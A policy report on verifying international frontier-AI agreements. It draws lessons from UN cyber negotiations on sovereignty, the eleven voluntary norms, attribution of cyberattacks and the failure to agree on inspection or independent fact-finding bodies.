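# Verifying International AI Safety Agreements: Lessons from the UN Cyber Negotiations on Sovereignty, Attribution and Inspection

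## What did states negotiate at the UN about cyberspace, and what is AI verification?

Since 1998, UN member states have discussed how governments should behave in cyberspace. The talks cover hostile computer operations between states, the international law that applies to them, and practical steps such as exchanging emergency contacts. They have produced eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum, but no treaty, no agreed way to establish who carried out an attack, and no right to inspect another state's networks.

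Governments and researchers have begun to consider international agreements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether the parties to such an agreement are keeping it. It would quickly raise the issue of digital sovereignty, a state's claim to final authority over the networks, data, hardware and digital activity on its territory, which also recurs throughout the UN cyber talks. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, has already looked to the cyber talks for lessons about military AI.

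### From the 1998 resolution to the Global Mechanism

Russia opened the subject in 1998 with a draft resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), is modest. In it the Assembly invited states to send in their views on information security, on basic definitions and on whether it would be advisable to develop "international principles". There is no treaty in it, although Russia wanted one. James A. Lewis, who advised the 2015 expert group, wrote in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026) that Russia's original goal was to constrain the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind. Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), in *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues*,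 also linked the initiative to American technological dominance. (She was Estonia's expert in the sixth group, so both accounts come from the side that opposed a treaty.)

The work then moved to Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), a format the UN uses to study difficult security topics. Each cyber GGE had members from 15 to 25 states, met in private and could issue a substantive report only if every member agreed. Two Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs) followed, which were open to all 193 member states but also worked by consensus.

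| Years | Forum | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | First GGE | 15 | No consensus |
| 2009–2010 | Second GGE | 15 | Short report recommending dialogue and confidence-building |
| 2012–2013 | Third GGE | 15 | Report: international law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–2015 | Fourth GGE | 20 | Report: eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | Fifth GGE | 25 | No consensus |
| 2019–2021 | Sixth GGE | 25 | Report: further guidance on the eleven norms |
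| 2019–2021 | First OEWG | All states | Report building on the earlier GGEs |
| 2021–2025 | Second OEWG | All states | Three annual reports and a final report |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | All states | Permanent forum |

Four of the six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) and both Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs) reached consensus, according to Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) in *Introduction*, which opens a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The United Nations report of 2005 officially attributed the first failure to the complexity of the issues. One issue was whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it, according to UNODA's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office. Lewis, writing for RUSI, instead blames American opposition. The fifth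 GGE broke down in 2017, largely over international law.

After that failure, the United States and Russia each proposed a plan to the General Assembly. The American draft, the UN General Assembly's *Advancing responsible State behaviour* (2018), had 36 sponsors, most of them European, and led to the sixth GGE. The Assembly also approved Russia's alternative, the first OEWG, by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018). The two groups worked in parallel from 2019 to 2021 on much the same agenda. Western diplomats had feared that the open group would undo what the expert groups had agreed, but Tiirmaa-Klaar recalls that most of the newcomers insisted on building on it.

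She also argues that the GGEs reached consensus when tension between the leading powers was fairly low, or when those powers had some other shared interest in agreeing. That fits 2021, when the sixth group finished shortly before a summit between the American and Russian presidents. It fits 2025 less well, because the second OEWG negotiated through the war in Ukraine and still adopted the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (United Nations, 2025) by consensus on 11 July 2025. States reached this consensus by limiting what the report covered. They reaffirmed the existing norms, agreed on the design of a permanent forum and postponed most of what divided them. *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) includes worries about sovereignty among the reasons states would not go further, though the proposals that worried them were mostly voluntary.

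The permanent forum is the Global Mechanism, which held its first meeting in March 2026 and its first substantive session that July.

### The eleven norms

Lewis calls the 2015 agreement the high-water mark of the talks, and nobody has added a norm since. The full list is in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). In shortened form, states should:

- (a) cooperate on measures that make the use of digital technology more stable and secure;
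- (b) consider all relevant information after an incident, including its context and the difficulty of attribution (establishing who was responsible);
- (c) not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means;
- (d) consider how best to exchange information, assist one another and prosecute terrorist and criminal use;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
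- (f) not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its operation;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from their own territory, with due regard for sovereignty;
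- (i) take reasonable steps to secure supply chains, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
- (j) encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities and share remedies;
- (k) not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own for malicious activity.

Only (c), (f) and (k) are worded as prohibitions. The rest call for cooperation, protection or care, and a state could claim to follow most of them with very little evidence. Espionage, which Lewis counts among the main problems of cybersecurity, is missing because negotiators routinely excluded it from the talks.

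The experts also wrote that norms allow "the international community" to assess what states do and intend, but did not name anyone to do this.

### The two camps and the states outside them

One camp, led by Russia, wants new, legally binding rules, and China, Iran and others share much of its position. *Regulating Cyberspace* (Marconi and Greco, 2025) includes a table of national positions in which Russia and China regard the existing framework as inadequate and want sovereignty at the centre of a new one. Russia's delegation pressed for binding agreements again in July 2026, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). China, however, supports carrying out the existing norms while calling for additional ones, and it did not co-sponsor Russia's plan for a permanent working group that would negotiate a convention.

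The other camp is the United States, the members of the European Union and partners such as Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They hold that existing international law, including the UN Charter, already covers cyberspace, that voluntary norms supplement it, and that the remaining work is to put both into practice. They distrust a treaty partly because of who proposed it. Tiirmaa-Klaar describes a fear that authoritarian governments would use a new treaty to legitimise censorship and take more control of the internet. Another reason is self-interest. Lewis argues in his RUSI commentary that no major power is willing to give up offensive cyber operations, and that some Western governments did not mind a deadlock that left their own freedom of action intact.

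Many states belong to neither camp. India has backed both American and Russian proposals, South Africa supports binding obligations without adopting the rest of the Russian programme, and Indonesia sees value in both a rules-based regime and voluntary norms. The votes give a rough measure of how many such states there are. In 2018, 119 states voted for Russia's working group. In 2022, by Marconi and Greco's account, 157 voted for the Programme of Action, a rival plan with Western support that Russia and China opposed. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 83 must have voted for both. Marconi and Greco's description of these countries, mostly developing ones, as largely neutral or passive is probably out of date, since Dominioni and Persi Paoli found that the number of African states speaking rose markedly during the second OEWG.

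The camps disagree about whether rules should be binding, which is a separate question from whether anyone can check compliance. A treaty can be binding without providing any means of checking. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement among states to limit the spread of missiles, still watch for breaches using shared intelligence and national technical means, which are a state's own tools for observing others from outside, such as satellites.

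### Why states would want an AI agreement checked

A simple rule might bar developers from widely deploying a model above a stated training size until it has gone through agreed safety tests. Training size here means compute, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations and each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second (both figures are illustrative), training a model of that size would take 10¹¹ chip-seconds. That is nearly 3,200 years on one chip, or 58 days on 20,000 chips.

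A developer that follows such a rule and waits for the tests loses time to a competitor that skips them, and a government that holds its companies back may fear that another government is quietly letting its own go ahead. Each might want everyone to test but refuse to be the only one doing so. The agreement could fail from suspicion alone, even if nobody cheats, because an honest state has no way to prove that it is complying. This is why Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on verifiability, meaning how well the states involved can determine whether others are complying.

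### Four steps from a rule to a response

The process begins with a checkable rule. The sample rule needs more detail before anyone could apply it. For example, it must specify whether later fine-tuning counts towards training size, and whether a model is "widely deployed" if a company gives it to 50,000 employees and no customers. Negotiators can settle such points in advance, but they have more trouble with a rule that depends on motive. In 2015, the United States and China each promised not to steal trade secrets by cyber means for commercial advantage. Both accepted spying on companies for national security, but they disagreed about what national security covered. By Lewis's account, the deal collapsed within months, partly for that reason.

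The next requirement is evidence, which for the sample rule would have to show how much compute went into a model, whether the tests took place and who can now use the model. This evidence might come from outside the country, from visits to data centres or from the chips themselves. Cyber operations are harder to document because they rely on secrecy and surprise. A victim may not notice one for some time, and must then work out who was behind it.

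Somebody must then judge the evidence, which rarely settles a case by itself. For example, a two-week gap in a data centre's records could mean a hidden training run or a broken meter. The parties could each decide for themselves, or leave the decision to a joint commission or an international body. States never chose between these options in the cyber talks.

The last step is a response, which could range from a request for an explanation to sanctions or withdrawal from the agreement. Speed matters for the AI rule because once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, the copies cannot be recalled. The Security Council has the strongest powers of any UN body, and all member states must carry out its decisions, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them.

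A transparency measure is information a state gives about its own conduct, which others may be unable to check. For example, a government's announcement that its largest developer has completed the agreed tests is a transparency measure, even if the announcement is compulsory. Verification requires that another party can compare the announcement with evidence the government does not control. Declarations are still useful because they give a checker something definite to confirm or refute, but the cyber talks went little further than declarations. The measures in the 2015 United Nations report include contact points and the voluntary sharing of national views, laws and strategies, with no procedure for testing what a state submits.

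Lewis considers third-party verification of cyber norms "technically difficult and politically unacceptable", but the technical difficulty may not carry over to AI. He points out that traditional arms control used thresholds, numerical ceilings and geographic limits, and that nobody can see how to apply these to cyber operations. The sample AI rule does have a threshold, and the chips needed to cross it are housed in buildings. Harack and colleagues conclude that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Political agreement may be harder to reach. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would require special verification hardware inside data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre to run the checks. Governments that objected to much milder proposals in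 the cyber talks would have to agree to both.

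## What do states protect when they invoke digital sovereignty?

Several governments have written down what they mean by digital sovereignty. They agree that a state has authority over the networks and data on its territory, but disagree about what outsiders may do there without permission.

### What China and Russia have written

At a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, Xi Jinping put national sovereignty first among the principles he proposed for governing the internet, according to China Daily's *National sovereignty applies to cyberspace* (2016). A security law that took effect that year obliges the Chinese government to protect sovereignty in cyberspace. In *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (December 2021), China claims "internal supremacy and external independence" over digital infrastructure, organisations, activities and data on its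 territory. The claim covers cables, buildings, technical standards, software, online content and the people who use it. China also claims some jurisdiction over activities abroad that have a genuine link to China.

The passage that matters most for verification prohibits states from accessing each other's digital infrastructure without permission and from spying on each other by digital means.

China had already applied this idea to companies in its Global Initiative on Data Security, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced in September 2020. The initiative says that states should not obtain data located in another country through companies or individuals without that country's permission. For example, it would breach this principle if an American cloud company told the US government, without China's permission, what a customer was computing in a Chinese data centre. China also had a commercial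 reason to launch the initiative, because the United States had expanded a campaign to keep Chinese suppliers out of its networks a month earlier.

Russia's main text is the *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* on international information security, a draft for a treaty. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria sent the latest version to the UN Secretary-General in May 2023, and Venezuela and Cuba later joined as co-sponsors. NAIIS, a Russian association for information security, was still promoting the draft in July 2026, when it told an informal meeting of the Global Mechanism that the forum should work towards binding obligations based on it.

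The Russian list of threats covers much more than hacking. It includes some states monopolising technology markets, and information that harms a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". Each state would have the right to manage its own "information and cultural space" under national law.

The draft also provides for verification, which is surprising from a government with such a broad view of sovereignty. Russia proposes a mechanism under UN auspices that would respect "the sovereign equality of States", and leaves the details to negotiation. Its examples are permanent bodies in which all parties sit and regular review conferences. Governments discuss compliance in such settings, but the draft does not mention inspectors or access to anyone's computers. Still, by proposing a verification mechanism, Russia has accepted that some form of checking is compatible with sovereignty.

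### Is sovereignty a rule that a state can break?

Lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation can be illegal simply because it violates another state's sovereignty. If sovereignty is a rule, breaking it is an internationally wrongful act. The offender must stop and make reparation, and the victim may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be unlawful. If sovereignty is only a principle, it is the basis for other rules, such as the bans on force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and an operation is illegal only if it breaks one of those rules.

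The United Kingdom takes the second view. Its *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) argues that a prohibition needs a clear basis in customary law or a treaty, and that the general concept of sovereignty does not provide one. An older count by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, found no other state that had adopted this position, although the US Department of Defense had endorsed it.

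Most states that have stated a position take the first view. The African Union adopted a common position in January 2024, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, and the EU followed that November with the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024). Together they cover more than 80 states. Andrea Gronke and Dominique Steinbrecher's chapter on international law in Dominioni and Persi Paoli's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (2026) also lists Brazil, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, Thailand and Vietnam among the states that argued for a rule in the second OEWG. Supporters of a rule did not get consensus, and Israel was among the states that urged caution about settling the matter there. The reports state only that sovereignty and the norms and principles that flow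 from it "apply" to states' use of digital technology, wording that both sides can accept.

The states that treat sovereignty as a rule also disagree about how much harm it takes to break it. Suppose an intelligence agency secretly enters the network of a foreign data centre, reads the logs to see how many chips are working on one job, and leaves without changing anything. None of the five positions below deals with this exact case, but each implies whether the agency broke the rule.

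| Position | Is sovereignty itself a rule? | Is the secret log-reading unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
| China (2021) | Yes | Yes, because nobody gave permission |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Yes, however little harm it does |
| Norway (2021) | Yes | Depends on the nature, scale and consequences of the intrusion |
| European Union (2024) | Yes | Possibly, if it infringes territorial integrity, or interferes with or usurps government functions |
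| United Kingdom (2021) | No | Not on grounds of sovereignty alone |

The African Union has a political reason for rejecting even harmless intrusions. States differ so much in technical ability that a rule tolerating them would in practice be a privilege of the strongest. According to *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), the African Union's statement seriously weakens the argument that spying is lawful as long as it causes no damage. State practice supports that argument, though, since states spy on each other constantly.

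An AI agreement could avoid most of this dispute, because each of these positions allows for consent. China objects to access "without permission" and the African Union to "unauthorized access", while the EU lists the target state's consent among the circumstances that make an otherwise wrongful act lawful. Remote monitoring that a state has accepted by treaty would therefore not violate its sovereignty under any of these positions. But the consent would cover only what the treaty permits. If a treaty let an inspectorate read power meters and chip counts, and the inspectorate also copied a customer's files, the parties would return to the dispute set out in the table above.

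The dispute matters more for evidence that a state gathers on its own. A satellite can photograph a data centre without entering anyone's territory. But a government that discovered a hidden training run by hacking would have to admit to the hack to prove its case, and would show the other side how it got in. China and the African Union would consider the hack itself a violation.

### Six interests behind the word

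Two states can object to the same proposal on grounds of sovereignty but be protecting different interests. *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Kułaga, 2024) sorts national positions into three legal models. For verification, it is more useful to ask what a state would lose by agreeing. This report therefore uses its own classification of six interests, described below. Governments do not use this classification, and a single objection often involves several of the interests.

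Territorial control is a state's interest in being the only authority that acts on its territory. Russia has not joined the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention. One article of the convention lets police access data stored in another member state without asking that state's government, if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees. *Online Warfare*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, reports that Russia rejected cyber operations by foreign services on its territory as a violation of its sovereignty. This interest is at stake whenever inspectors cross a border, even if they learn nothing sensitive.

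States also want to keep foreigners from learning their secrets. The UK takes a narrow view of sovereignty, but it maintains that states have no general legal duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation. It also argues that warning an opponent before taking countermeasures could expose "highly sensitive capabilities". The United States is at least as guarded. Barack Obama signed a secret directive on offensive cyber operations in 2012, and the public read it only because Edward Snowden leaked it the next year. A government that hides even its rules for such operations is unlikely to let foreigners look freely around a data centre that runs military software.

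Governments defend their companies' commercial secrets. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars the three governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition for its sale. Regulators can still require the code for a specific investigation if they protect it from disclosure. This exception is a useful precedent for AI inspectors, who might need to examine a company's training records without being free to pass them on. But it concerns governments regulating their own markets, and a company may trust a domestic regulator more than an inspection team that includes nationals of a rival power.

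One interest states protect is control of information, meaning what people may read and say. When states negotiated the UN Convention against Cybercrime, Russia (2024) complained that the draft left out the extremist offences it had proposed throughout the talks. China claims a right to stop foreign organisations from spreading content that seriously damages its national security. Inspectors would hardly affect this control by counting chips, but they might by testing what a model will tell its users, particularly if they ask political questions.

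Technological independence means not having to rely on equipment or services that another state can cut off or tamper with. Russia's draft treaty would prohibit states from using technological dominance to limit other states' access to advanced products. The second OEWG's final report also allows the Global Mechanism to discuss access to digital products as a confidence-building measure. Weber (2025), in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions*, thinks this helps Iran, Russia and China to argue against Western sanctions. The EU also worries about depending on foreign technology. The European Commission has had an executive vice-president for "tech sovereignty" since 2024, and the EU aims to make 20 per cent of the world's chips by 2030. If a single country supplied the monitoring hardware for an AI agreement, the EU might dislike the arrangement for some of the same reasons as China.

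States that demand equal standing want the same rules to apply to everyone and want everyone to help write them. This demand lies behind the African Union's argument about harmless intrusions, and also behind smaller procedural disputes. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that the chair had picked the officials who lead the Global Mechanism's working groups herself, and that in July 2026 Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all member states should choose them. The demand has already reached AI diplomacy. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) quotes a Russian diplomat who presented it as a stand against the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations.

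*Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) contrasts Russian and Chinese support for strict national control with American and European support for an open internet. This contrast is fair for control of information, but not for military secrets, source code and chip supply, which Western governments also protect.

### Is sovereignty a bargaining position or a fixed commitment?

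A negotiator who meets a sovereignty objection needs to know whether concessions could resolve it. States may raise sovereignty when a proposal would harm their interests and drop it once they get enough in return, or they may mean it, in which case no offer would change their minds.

There is some evidence for bargaining. China's 2021 paper condemns all digital espionage against other states, yet by Lewis's account China accepted some of it in its 2015 deal with the United States. Russia also seems to have been flexible over the cybercrime convention. It started that process and wanted a treaty that covered extremism and "discrediting the authorities". Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* describes the result as a convention on hacking and fraud. Russia still signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, as did China and Iran, according to cctld.ru, the website of Russia's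 domain-name administrator. Meduza reports that Russia plans to ratify it with reservations, whose extent is not yet known. Negotiations on an additional protocol begin in Vienna in January 2027, according to RAPSI's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). Russia may try to use them to add the offences that the convention left out.

During those talks, in July 2024, Russia (2024) reserved its position on the entire text in a dispute about one of its delegates, which it wanted referred to the UN committee that deals with the host country. The reservation may have had nothing to do with the substance of the text, so it probably tells us little about Russia's bargaining position.

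The convention is weaker evidence of flexibility on sovereignty than it first appears, because Russia compromised on which crimes to include but gave up nothing on foreign access. Under an article on the protection of sovereignty, no state has the right to perform functions on another's territory that the other reserves for its own authorities. A state could therefore sign such a treaty even if it would never admit a foreign investigator.

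China has put sovereignty first since at least 2015, but that consistency does not show whether it would trade the position away, because repeating a position is easy when nobody offers anything for giving it up. The second OEWG did not really test whether states would give ground either. Weber complains that Western states never seriously threatened to derail the process, and so never forced Russia to make a real concession.

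Negotiators could get better evidence by changing one part of an offer at a time. Suppose a state says it refuses inspectors because they might see military work. Negotiators could keep the inspection the same and offer something unrelated, such as looser export controls on chips. If the state then accepts, it was willing to trade its objection away. Or they could offer nothing extra and redesign the visit so that inspectors cannot see the military work. A state that meant its objection should then become more willing to accept, while one holding out for concessions should raise a new objection. A refusal would also be more convincing if the state gave up an agreement it clearly wanted, or if it did not demand from its rivals the access it refused to give them.

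States' willingness to compromise probably depends on which interest they are protecting. Negotiators can meet a demand for equal standing by giving every state the same obligations and a seat on the governing body, and the other parties give up fairly little unless they wanted special rights. Military secrets are much harder to trade, for the United States as well as for Russia and China. Yet all three have admitted foreign inspectors to sensitive sites under arms control treaties, so even there a refusal need not be final.

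## Why did states not agree on how to attribute cyberattacks?

A state has to establish who carried out a cyberattack before it can respond. Governments agreed at the UN that this is difficult and that accusations need evidence, but not on who decides whether the evidence is good enough. The main reason is that blaming a state can entitle the victim to retaliate against it.

### How investigators build a case

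Suppose hackers cut off a region's electricity. Investigators would begin with technical attribution, which means tracing the attack to particular machines and, if possible, to the people using them. They would recover the malicious software, look for the servers that controlled it, and compare both with earlier attacks, since hackers often reuse code. The hackers' working hours may also suggest a time zone.

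Such clues can mislead, because a careful attacker can copy another group's code or work during another country's office hours. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, includes the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde as an example of a false flag. The attackers posed as supporters of Islamic State, but investigators came to suspect a Russian group. Investigators therefore also consider who had a motive, and government agencies can add intelligence such as intercepted messages. Their conclusion is a judgement of probability, and there is no common scale for expressing it. Davis and colleagues found that companies and agencies used different methods, different measures of confidence and even different names for the same hackers.

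Legal attribution means deciding whether a state is responsible for what the hackers did. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) describes the two most likely grounds. Either the hackers belonged to an organ of the state, such as its armed forces, or they were private actors who followed the state's instructions or worked under its effective control. If the hackers in the electricity example were criminals whom a government merely tolerated, the attack would normally not count as the government's act. The government might still have ignored the norm against knowingly letting others use its territory for wrongful acts.

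Political attribution is the decision to accuse a state, publicly or in private. A government can be fairly sure who attacked it and keep quiet. Hackers stole tens of millions of sensitive records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and many people believed China was responsible, but as of 2017 the US government had not publicly accused China. Shany and Schmitt suggest that a victim may stay silent because it is embarrassed, does not want to reveal what its investigators can detect, or fears pressure at home to retaliate.

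### Why accusers withhold their best evidence

Forensic traces can often connect an attack to a known group, but showing that a ministry ordered it usually takes further evidence, such as an intercepted call or access to the group's own computers. A government that publishes this evidence is likely to lose the source. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, noted in a 2017 account of the UN talks that even some partners would not accept American claims without evidence, while the United States and Britain would not want to share their sources and methods.

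Attributing a cyberattack does not always require secret evidence. Davis and colleagues point to many private investigations that reached well-supported conclusions without specialised intelligence. But they expect some cases to be impossible to settle without it. This is probably more likely when a capable state has taken care to hide its attack.

### What the 2015 and 2021 reports say

The 2015 United Nations report deals with attribution in two sentences of its chapter on international law. One says that an indication that an attack came from a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself to attribute the activity to that State". This is sensible because attackers routinely work through hijacked computers in other countries. The other says that when states are accused of wrongful acts, the accusations "should be substantiated".

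The text does not specify to whom the accuser must substantiate its claim, how strong the evidence must be, or whether anyone else may see it. Governments that are often accused, such as Russia's and China's, can read it as requiring the accuser to produce its proof or withdraw the charge, while governments that make accusations can read it as requiring good grounds, which they may keep secret. The second reading fits the British position that states have no general legal duty to publish their evidence. The text supports accused states in recognizing that an attack's origin may not be enough to attribute it to a state, but it helps them less on disclosure, which it does not mention.

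The sixth expert group turned these sentences into something closer to a procedure. Its 2021 United Nations report advises a victim state to consider the incident's technical features, scale, impact and wider context, along with the results of consultations with the other state. The victim should notify the state from which the activity seems to come. That state should acknowledge the message, without necessarily accepting its contents, and make reasonable efforts to help establish what happened. The report repeats the 2015 wording and adds that holding a state responsible "involves complex technical, legal and political considerations".

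Tiirmaa-Klaar counts the paragraphs on attribution among the gains for Western governments in 2021. They also have some value for the accused, since consultation lets a suspect answer before the victim reaches a conclusion, though it also gives a guilty state time to remove traces. The report sets no standard of proof and no deadline for a reply, and it names nobody to hear the case if the two states still disagree. It suggests only that future UN work could look for "common understandings" on attribution.

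### The breakdown of 2017

The fifth group failed between these two reports. Its experts held four week-long sessions and agreed on a good deal. Karsten Geier, the German diplomat who chaired them, later listed their ideas in the United Nations' *First Committee, 19th meeting* (2017), including procedures for officially notifying another state of an incident and templates for judging an incident's severity.

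The dispute concerned paragraph 34 of the draft report, on international law. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), the paragraph would have added three items to the legal principles agreed in 2015. The first was self-defence, which under Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force after an armed attack. The second was the right to respond to wrongful acts, a veiled reference to countermeasures, which must stop short of force. The third was international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight.

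CCDCOE's *Back to Square One?* names Russia, China and Cuba as the objectors. On 23 June, Rodríguez (2017) objected in *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session* that the draft treated malicious use of digital technology as equivalent to an armed attack. He feared that it would legitimise sanctions and even military action by "States claiming to be victims", and that the powerful would prevail at the expense of the vulnerable. He also rejected any reference to the law of war because he thought it would legitimise military action in cyberspace.

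China had warned for years that too much emphasis on the law of armed conflict would turn cyberspace into a "new battlefield", according to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy. Tiirmaa-Klaar recalls that in 2015 the experts listed principles such as proportionality and distinction without naming the body of law they come from, because one expert had raised this objection. Russia's negotiator, Andrei Krutskikh, said in August 2015 that the experts' report reflected the aim of Russia and its partners to prevent conflict in cyberspace and "not to legalize or regulate" it, according to Interfax's *UN report calls for avoiding military-political use of information technologies* (2015). He would probably have seen the additions proposed in 2017 as a reversal.

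Markoff (2017), the American expert, thought the objectors were the ones going back on earlier agreements. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, she argued that a report that covered peaceful settlement but left out the lawful responses to an attack would not deter attackers or make clear to victims that the law limits what they may do in return. She concluded that the states refusing to affirm these rules believed they were free to act in cyberspace without constraint.

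That conclusion does not follow in Cuba's case, since Rodríguez asked in the same session for a legally binding treaty. His own objection also has a weakness, because mentioning the right of self-defence would not have turned every intrusion into a reason for war. According to a second analysis in The Cipher Brief, the right exists whatever weapon the attacker uses, but only once the attack is serious enough to count as an armed attack. However, the experts had not agreed where that threshold lay, so Cuba had some reason to worry about who would apply it.

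Differences in power explain much of the disagreement. According to The Cipher Brief's account of the talks, Russia and China remembered the United States' interventions in Serbia and Iraq, and feared it would use the text to justify retaliation. A Chinese negotiator said in 2015 that the United States does whatever it wants and then calls it self-defence. Chinese officials also said privately that they were reluctant to commit to a position on the law while their cyber capabilities lagged behind America's. A weak state gains little from the right to take countermeasures, because it can rarely put enough pressure on a strong state to change its behaviour.

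Russia's interference in the 2016 US election had also made agreement harder by damaging relations. But the Western experts may have asked for more than they needed. The Cipher Brief's account blames the failure on their wish for detail, and argues that Article 51 binds Russia and China whether or not an expert group repeats it. By that reasoning, the United States gave up the agreed work on notification and incident assessment for a sentence that would not have changed its rights. Markoff, however, thought that leaving the sentence out would send a destabilising signal.

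Geier spent several more weeks looking for a compromise and proposed an extraordinary informal meeting. The overwhelming majority of the experts accepted his terms, but not all did, so the group issued no report.

The sixth group later settled one of the three disputes. Its report answered the Chinese objection fairly directly, stating that the law of war applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". The chapter on international law still names neither self-defence nor countermeasures, and refers instead to the right of states to take measures consistent with international law.

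Those two omissions are closely connected to attribution. A victim may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrongful act. If it identifies that state alone, using secret evidence, it in effect authorizes its own retaliation. A victim that retaliates against the wrong state breaks the law itself, but nobody has to review its evidence before it acts. But if a victim had to wait for the accused state to accept the evidence, it might never be able to respond. An independent judge could in principle have helped both victims and accused states.

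### Who would have judged the evidence?

In 2016 Microsoft called for an intergovernmental body to attribute cyberattacks, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* reports that Microsoft then paid for the RAND study, in which Davis and colleagues proposed keeping governments out. Their standing organisation of companies and other non-state experts would investigate major attacks, publish its evidence with its findings, and leave any punishment to others. In a passage quoted by the Internet Governance Project (2017), they called for members from "across geopolitical lines", so that political influence would be less likely to taint the results.

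A body of either design would have trouble getting evidence. One without government members could publish what it knows but would lack governments' intelligence, and Davis and colleagues accept that it could not decide some cases. An intergovernmental body might receive intelligence, but its members would include states that the intelligence was about. The comparison with the IAEA is also loose, because nuclear inspectors mostly visit sites that the host has declared, whereas an attribution team would start from the victim's computers and might need evidence from inside the suspect's.

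Later efforts did not get much further. The Hewlett Foundation, Mastercard and Microsoft sponsored the CyberPeace Institute, founded in 2019, which planned to coordinate investigations of sophisticated attacks. In 2020, Shany and Schmitt knew of no concrete effort to create a full international mechanism for attributing attacks to states. Their own project, partly funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, held workshops with officials and academics to find out who would want one. States with strong cyber capabilities showed little interest because they believed they could already deter attackers and hold them to account with their own investigators, alliances and sanctions. States with less technical capacity were more open to the idea, particularly as a way of shaming attackers.

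For the United States and Britain there was also the matter of secrets, and The Cipher Brief's account dismissed an IAEA-like body as "nonsensical" for that reason. The motives of Russia and China are less well documented. They could expect such a body to spend much of its time on accusations against them. They also had grounds to doubt its neutrality, since an American company had promoted the idea and four of the six investigation firms that Davis and colleagues give as examples are American. (One of the others, Kaspersky Lab, is Russian.)

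Still, neutral fact-finding has a precedent in Russian diplomacy. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens introduced the provisions on commissions of inquiry at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, a year after an explosion on an American warship in Havana had helped to start a war. According to Shany and Schmitt, states would use these commissions voluntarily to establish the facts of a dispute, counter inflammatory rumours and gain time.

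### Joint accusations and counter-accusations

Without a shared body to judge accusations, states with good intelligence continued to make their own, often together. The Cipher Brief's 2017 account recommended that perhaps a dozen like-minded countries agree to impose consequences for breaches of the norms. A joint accusation makes it harder for the accused to punish any one accuser. It also suggests that several agencies have examined the evidence, although they may all be relying on the same ally's intelligence.

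States now publicly attribute cyberattacks alongside the UN talks. In July 2025, within weeks of the second OEWG's last session, NATO condemned Russian cyberattacks on its members and Britain sanctioned Russia's military intelligence agency, according to The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda*. Some accusers also cite the UN norms, as France did in its first public attribution and Czechia has done too, according to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*.

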